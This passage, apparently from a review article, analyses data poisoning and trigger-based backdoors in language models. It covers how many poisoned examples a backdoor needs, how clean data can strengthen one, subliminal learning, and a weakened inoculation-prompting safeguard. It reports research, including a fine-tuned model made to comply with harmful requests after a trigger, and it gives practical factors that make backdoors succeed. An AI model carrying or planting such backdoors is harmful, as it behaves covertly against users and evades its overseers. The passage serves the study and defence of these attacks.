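The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which this hundredfold increase raises that number by only three or four, but they caution that other formulas could fit the same data about as well.

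### Description length or coincidence

For an ideal learner, the number of triggered errors needed to learn the error rule depends on the rule's description length and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In the measurements, too, the amount of clean data mattered little, but the networks needed many more errors than an ideal learner would. Suppose that the rule "after this string, print random tokens" takes 100 bits, and that a model without the rule gives a sudden switch to gibberish a probability of one in a million. Each poisoned document supplies about 20 bits of evidence, so an ideal learner would adopt the rule after five documents, while the networks needed at least twenty times as many.

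The first part of the prediction is untested, because Souly and colleagues did not vary the trigger's description length while keeping everything else fixed. A simpler explanation for a constant number could be that training on a clean document without the trigger may barely change the weights that respond to it. Clean text would then neither help nor hinder the backdoor, however long the rule is.

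Some of the evidence favours this simpler explanation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples. When they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90, although the rule's description length stayed the same. Krestnikov's networks never learned an error rule that a short program could compute, so a short description does not guarantee that a network will learn a rule, however many examples it sees.

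The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour and found that success after further clean training rose with model size. In single runs, it also fell sharply as the poisoned share fell. These runs all used the same amount of training text, so a smaller share also meant fewer poisoned examples, and the result could still be explained by a fixed but larger number.

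Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical mechanism, using a linear classifier with one added squared feature. The opponent controls a share π of one class, and the trigger moves an input by a distance α. In a purely linear classifier, the poison tilts the decision rule by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger moves an input by α in the same direction, so its score changes by about πα². If the squared feature has adapted to the trigger, its coefficient grows like πα² and its value like α², so its contribution to the score grows like πα⁴. To have the same effect with a hundredth as many poisoned examples, an opponent needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the one with the squared feature.

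On synthetic data with the statistics of two handwritten digits, poisoning 1% of the data with a trigger of strength 1 succeeded 97% of the time with the squared feature and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the nearly constant number of documents, but it matches that finding only loosely. For a fixed trigger strength α, πα⁴ still depends on the poisoned share π. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every dataset, but under the formula the trigger would have to be about twice as strong to offset a twentyfold fall in the share.

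### How poison lowers ordinary performance

A model with a backdoor can still answer ordinary prompts normally. The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on standard tests. The η/w bound also allows large errors in contexts too rare to affect an average. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) instead study how much a larger amount of poison harms performance on clean text.

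One study trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with conversations that had gibberish or French answers. It compared each model with a clean one of the same size and training length. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and during training.

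A fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models of learning predict a = 2. Suppose clean training brings the parameters to the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss surface. A poisoned share ε of the data moves the minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Near the original minimum, the clean loss grows with the square of the distance, so it rises by an amount proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent requires something that is not smooth in this sense.

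Their explanation combines rare, very informative examples with a limit on the influence of any single example. In their model, a learner estimates P numbers from D examples, each of which concerns only one of the numbers. The probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. The learner clips large examples at a level τ, and the labels of poisoned examples have errors proportional to τ. A higher τ preserves more of the clean signal but gives the poison more influence, so the learner chooses the τ that best balances the two.

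The result depends on how much data the learner has for each number. With P/D fixed, each number has only a few examples. Most have no poisoned example, but where one occurs, it moves the estimate by about τ and adds a squared error of about τ². The total error is then of order

τ^(−q) + ετ²,

which is smallest when τ is about ε^(−1/(q+2)). The remaining error is of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

With plenty of data, every number has many clean and many poisoned examples, so the poison moves each estimate only by about ετ. Clipping adds an error of about τ^(−(q−1)), and the total squared error is of order

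(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)².

The best τ is now about ε^(−1/q), which leaves an error of order ε^(2−2/q).

| Tail exponent q | Exponent, few examples per number | Exponent, many examples per number | Fall in harm when the poison falls tenfold, few / many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 2.7 / 4.6 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.2 / 10 times |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 4.0 / 22 times |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 4.6 / 32 times |

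Simulations by Halder and colleagues matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. For q = 2, the measured exponent moved from 1 to ½ as P/D increased. When data are scarce, removing most of the poison therefore helps less than one might hope. (Below q ≈ 1.24, the order of the two exponents reverses.)

The connection to language models is more tentative. A network learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply before it learns the flat ones. Halder and colleagues therefore suggest that the length of training acts like the clipping level, with longer training picking up more of both the rare clean signal and the poison. In a network with 168 million parameters, they found signs of the heavy-tailed distribution of curvatures that this argument depends on. They call the link a modelling hypothesis and say that very small shares of poisoned data need further experiments.

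An exact mixture would have an exponent of 1 for poison of this kind, because a small foreign share adds loss on clean sequences roughly in proportion to its size. The share can't be negative, so clean data put the mixture at the edge of its range rather than at the bottom of a bowl, and the bowl argument doesn't apply.

### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In the earlier digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues strengthened a trigger by adding clean images. They found a larger effect in language models. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned an unaltered copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

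When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, 72% of the answers to Michael were in German, and none of the answers to anyone else were. Longer training does not explain this, because the 5,000 lists alone had no effect when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as on the full mixture. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German answers.

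The effect does not require training a model on another model's outputs. In another experiment, the poison was 600 examples with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again for Michael. Training on these alone made Qwen3-8B answer like someone from the nineteenth century in 8% of cases. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised the rate to 72%, as scored by a judge model that the researchers considered lenient.

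The effect can also weaken a safety measure. In inoculation prompting, developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour in the training examples that show it, so that the model connects the behaviour with the request. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of cheating on tasks, all with such a request. Under the same request, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary ones, leaving only about 194 of cheating, the figure rose to 15.7%. A test of the cheating examples alone would have missed most of this effect. Under a normal prompt, the figure remained at 4.5%.

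For a universal predictor, clean data without the trigger makes triggered errors stand out, whatever the data's subject. The subject did matter in the German experiment, where the share of German answers fell to zero when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. In the cheating experiment, general instructions raised the rate only from 6.7% to 9.7%.

The regression model of Clarke and colleagues captures this difference. It predicts how much of the trait the model shows when a prompt contains the trigger:

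L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and s, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the network's resistance to connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

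When trained on the poisoned lists alone, the network connects the trait with the task, which is a larger feature than the name. Clean examples of the same task eliminate that explanation, as they did with the digits. After that, more clean data hardly helps, because L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), or 77% here, whereas the evidence available to a universal predictor would keep growing. When the name was also missing from the poisoned lists, the clean lists contradicted them, and the trait disappeared in all nine such tests.

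### Random and regular label errors

The theory predicts that random label errors mainly increase the amount of data a learner needs. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports results consistent with this for image classifiers. On small datasets, accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose. On the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose slightly even when half the labels were wrong. The paper attributes the rise to extra training, but the classifiers were also robust to wrong labels in a separate test with a fixed training budget.

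The number of classes also matters. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, a label retains 22% of its information with 10 classes and 40% with 1,000. The 1.28 million noisy labels then carry about as much information as 510,000 clean ones. But the number of classes can't explain the whole result. With 100 classes, a label would retain 35%, yet noise hurt a 100-class subset of ImageNet about as much as it hurt the small datasets. The subset's smaller size is the more likely reason.

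Fine-tuned language models can be more sensitive to wrong labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a comparison by Li and Sen in which wrong labels harmed such models more than spelling or grammar mistakes did. *MANTRA* (2025) found that label errors slowed the training of code models and reduced their accuracy. Qwen-2.5-Coder was notably sensitive, although earlier work had found larger models robust.

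Errors in a model's context show the difference between scattered and regular mistakes most directly. To test their effect, researchers give the model labelled examples in its prompt and have it label a new case. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that a wrong label reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points more than deleting the example did. A wrong label removes evidence for the right answer, as a deletion does, but also adds evidence for a rival. When all the wrong labels named the same rival, the loss was another 13 points greater than when they named different ones. A simple vote count suggests why. Suppose two similar examples have the right label and three have wrong ones. If the wrong labels are all different, the right label beats each rival by two votes to one, but if they are all the same, that rival wins by three to two.

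Even correct examples can mislead in this way. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) studies reworded examples whose labels are still correct. If many of them share a pattern, the model may treat it as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary cases. Error rule B gained weight through the same kind of regularity, and it overtook the noise hypothesis once enough errors fitted it.

If every label in the context is wrong in the same way, a Bayesian learner should eventually accept the new meaning. Suppose it starts with 50 bits in favour of the usual labels and allows for a 5% error rate under either meaning. Each reversed example supplies 4.2 bits of evidence for the new meaning, so the learner switches after twelve. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn such reassigned labels, including some that use a compact running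 memory instead of accessing the whole context. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), by contrast, reports that small language models cannot flip the meaning of their labels. Such models either start with far more than 50 bits in favour of the usual labels or do not combine evidence as a Bayesian learner would.

### Labels and lists written by other models

The number lists from the German-speaking model are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait isn't visible in them. Earlier work cited by Clarke and colleagues found that this happens only if both models start from the same weights. Description length does not obviously explain this condition. Unlike a universal predictor's forecasts, a network's depend on its initial weights as well as the symbols it reads.

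The source of model-written labels can matter more than their quality. *Consistency training* trains a model on its own labels, chosen for their agreement with each other. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect of replacing some of these labels with labels from other models. Labels from a weaker model with 8 billion parameters doubled the paper's measure of suppression, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Labels from a stronger model with 70 billion parameters reduced it from 24.9% to 2.4%. The paper suggests that the weaker model's labels were more varied, or closer to what the trained model already represented. If so, the number of wrong labels would be a poor predictor of the harm they do.

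### What carries over from ideal learners

Two of the ideal learner's properties hold fairly well in networks. Regular errors usually do more harm than random ones, and the number of examples needed to establish a trigger hardly depends on the amount of clean data. The reasons seem to differ, however, because a network's inductive biases come from its architecture, training method and earlier data.

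The training method alone can determine whether a network learns a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues repeated the German experiment on another model, using plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, the model never answered Michael in German. Earlier training data can also matter. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), language models tolerated noisy text better after brief initial training on the output of random neural networks. This initial training plays a role similar to the choice of a universal computer, which also determines which patterns are simple.

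Unlike an ideal learner, networks are also affected by how examples are grouped, because they average over a batch of many examples before each change to their weights. Souly and colleagues found that a trigger needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. They tentatively suggest that the network needs a certain number of separate steps with poisoned data. But Clarke and colleagues found that when there were few poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

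The order of the data has effects that description length does not predict. Twenty examples were enough to poison Llama at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not after a long series of clean examples. An ideal learner would find errors more surprising after a long clean record, so the later poisoned examples should have had a greater effect.

Networks also gradually forget a backdoor when they are trained on clean data. After the poisoning stopped, clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, and 100,000 clean examples nearly removed the one in Llama. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model. A universal predictor that had learned the trigger would retain it no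 matter how much trigger-free data followed.
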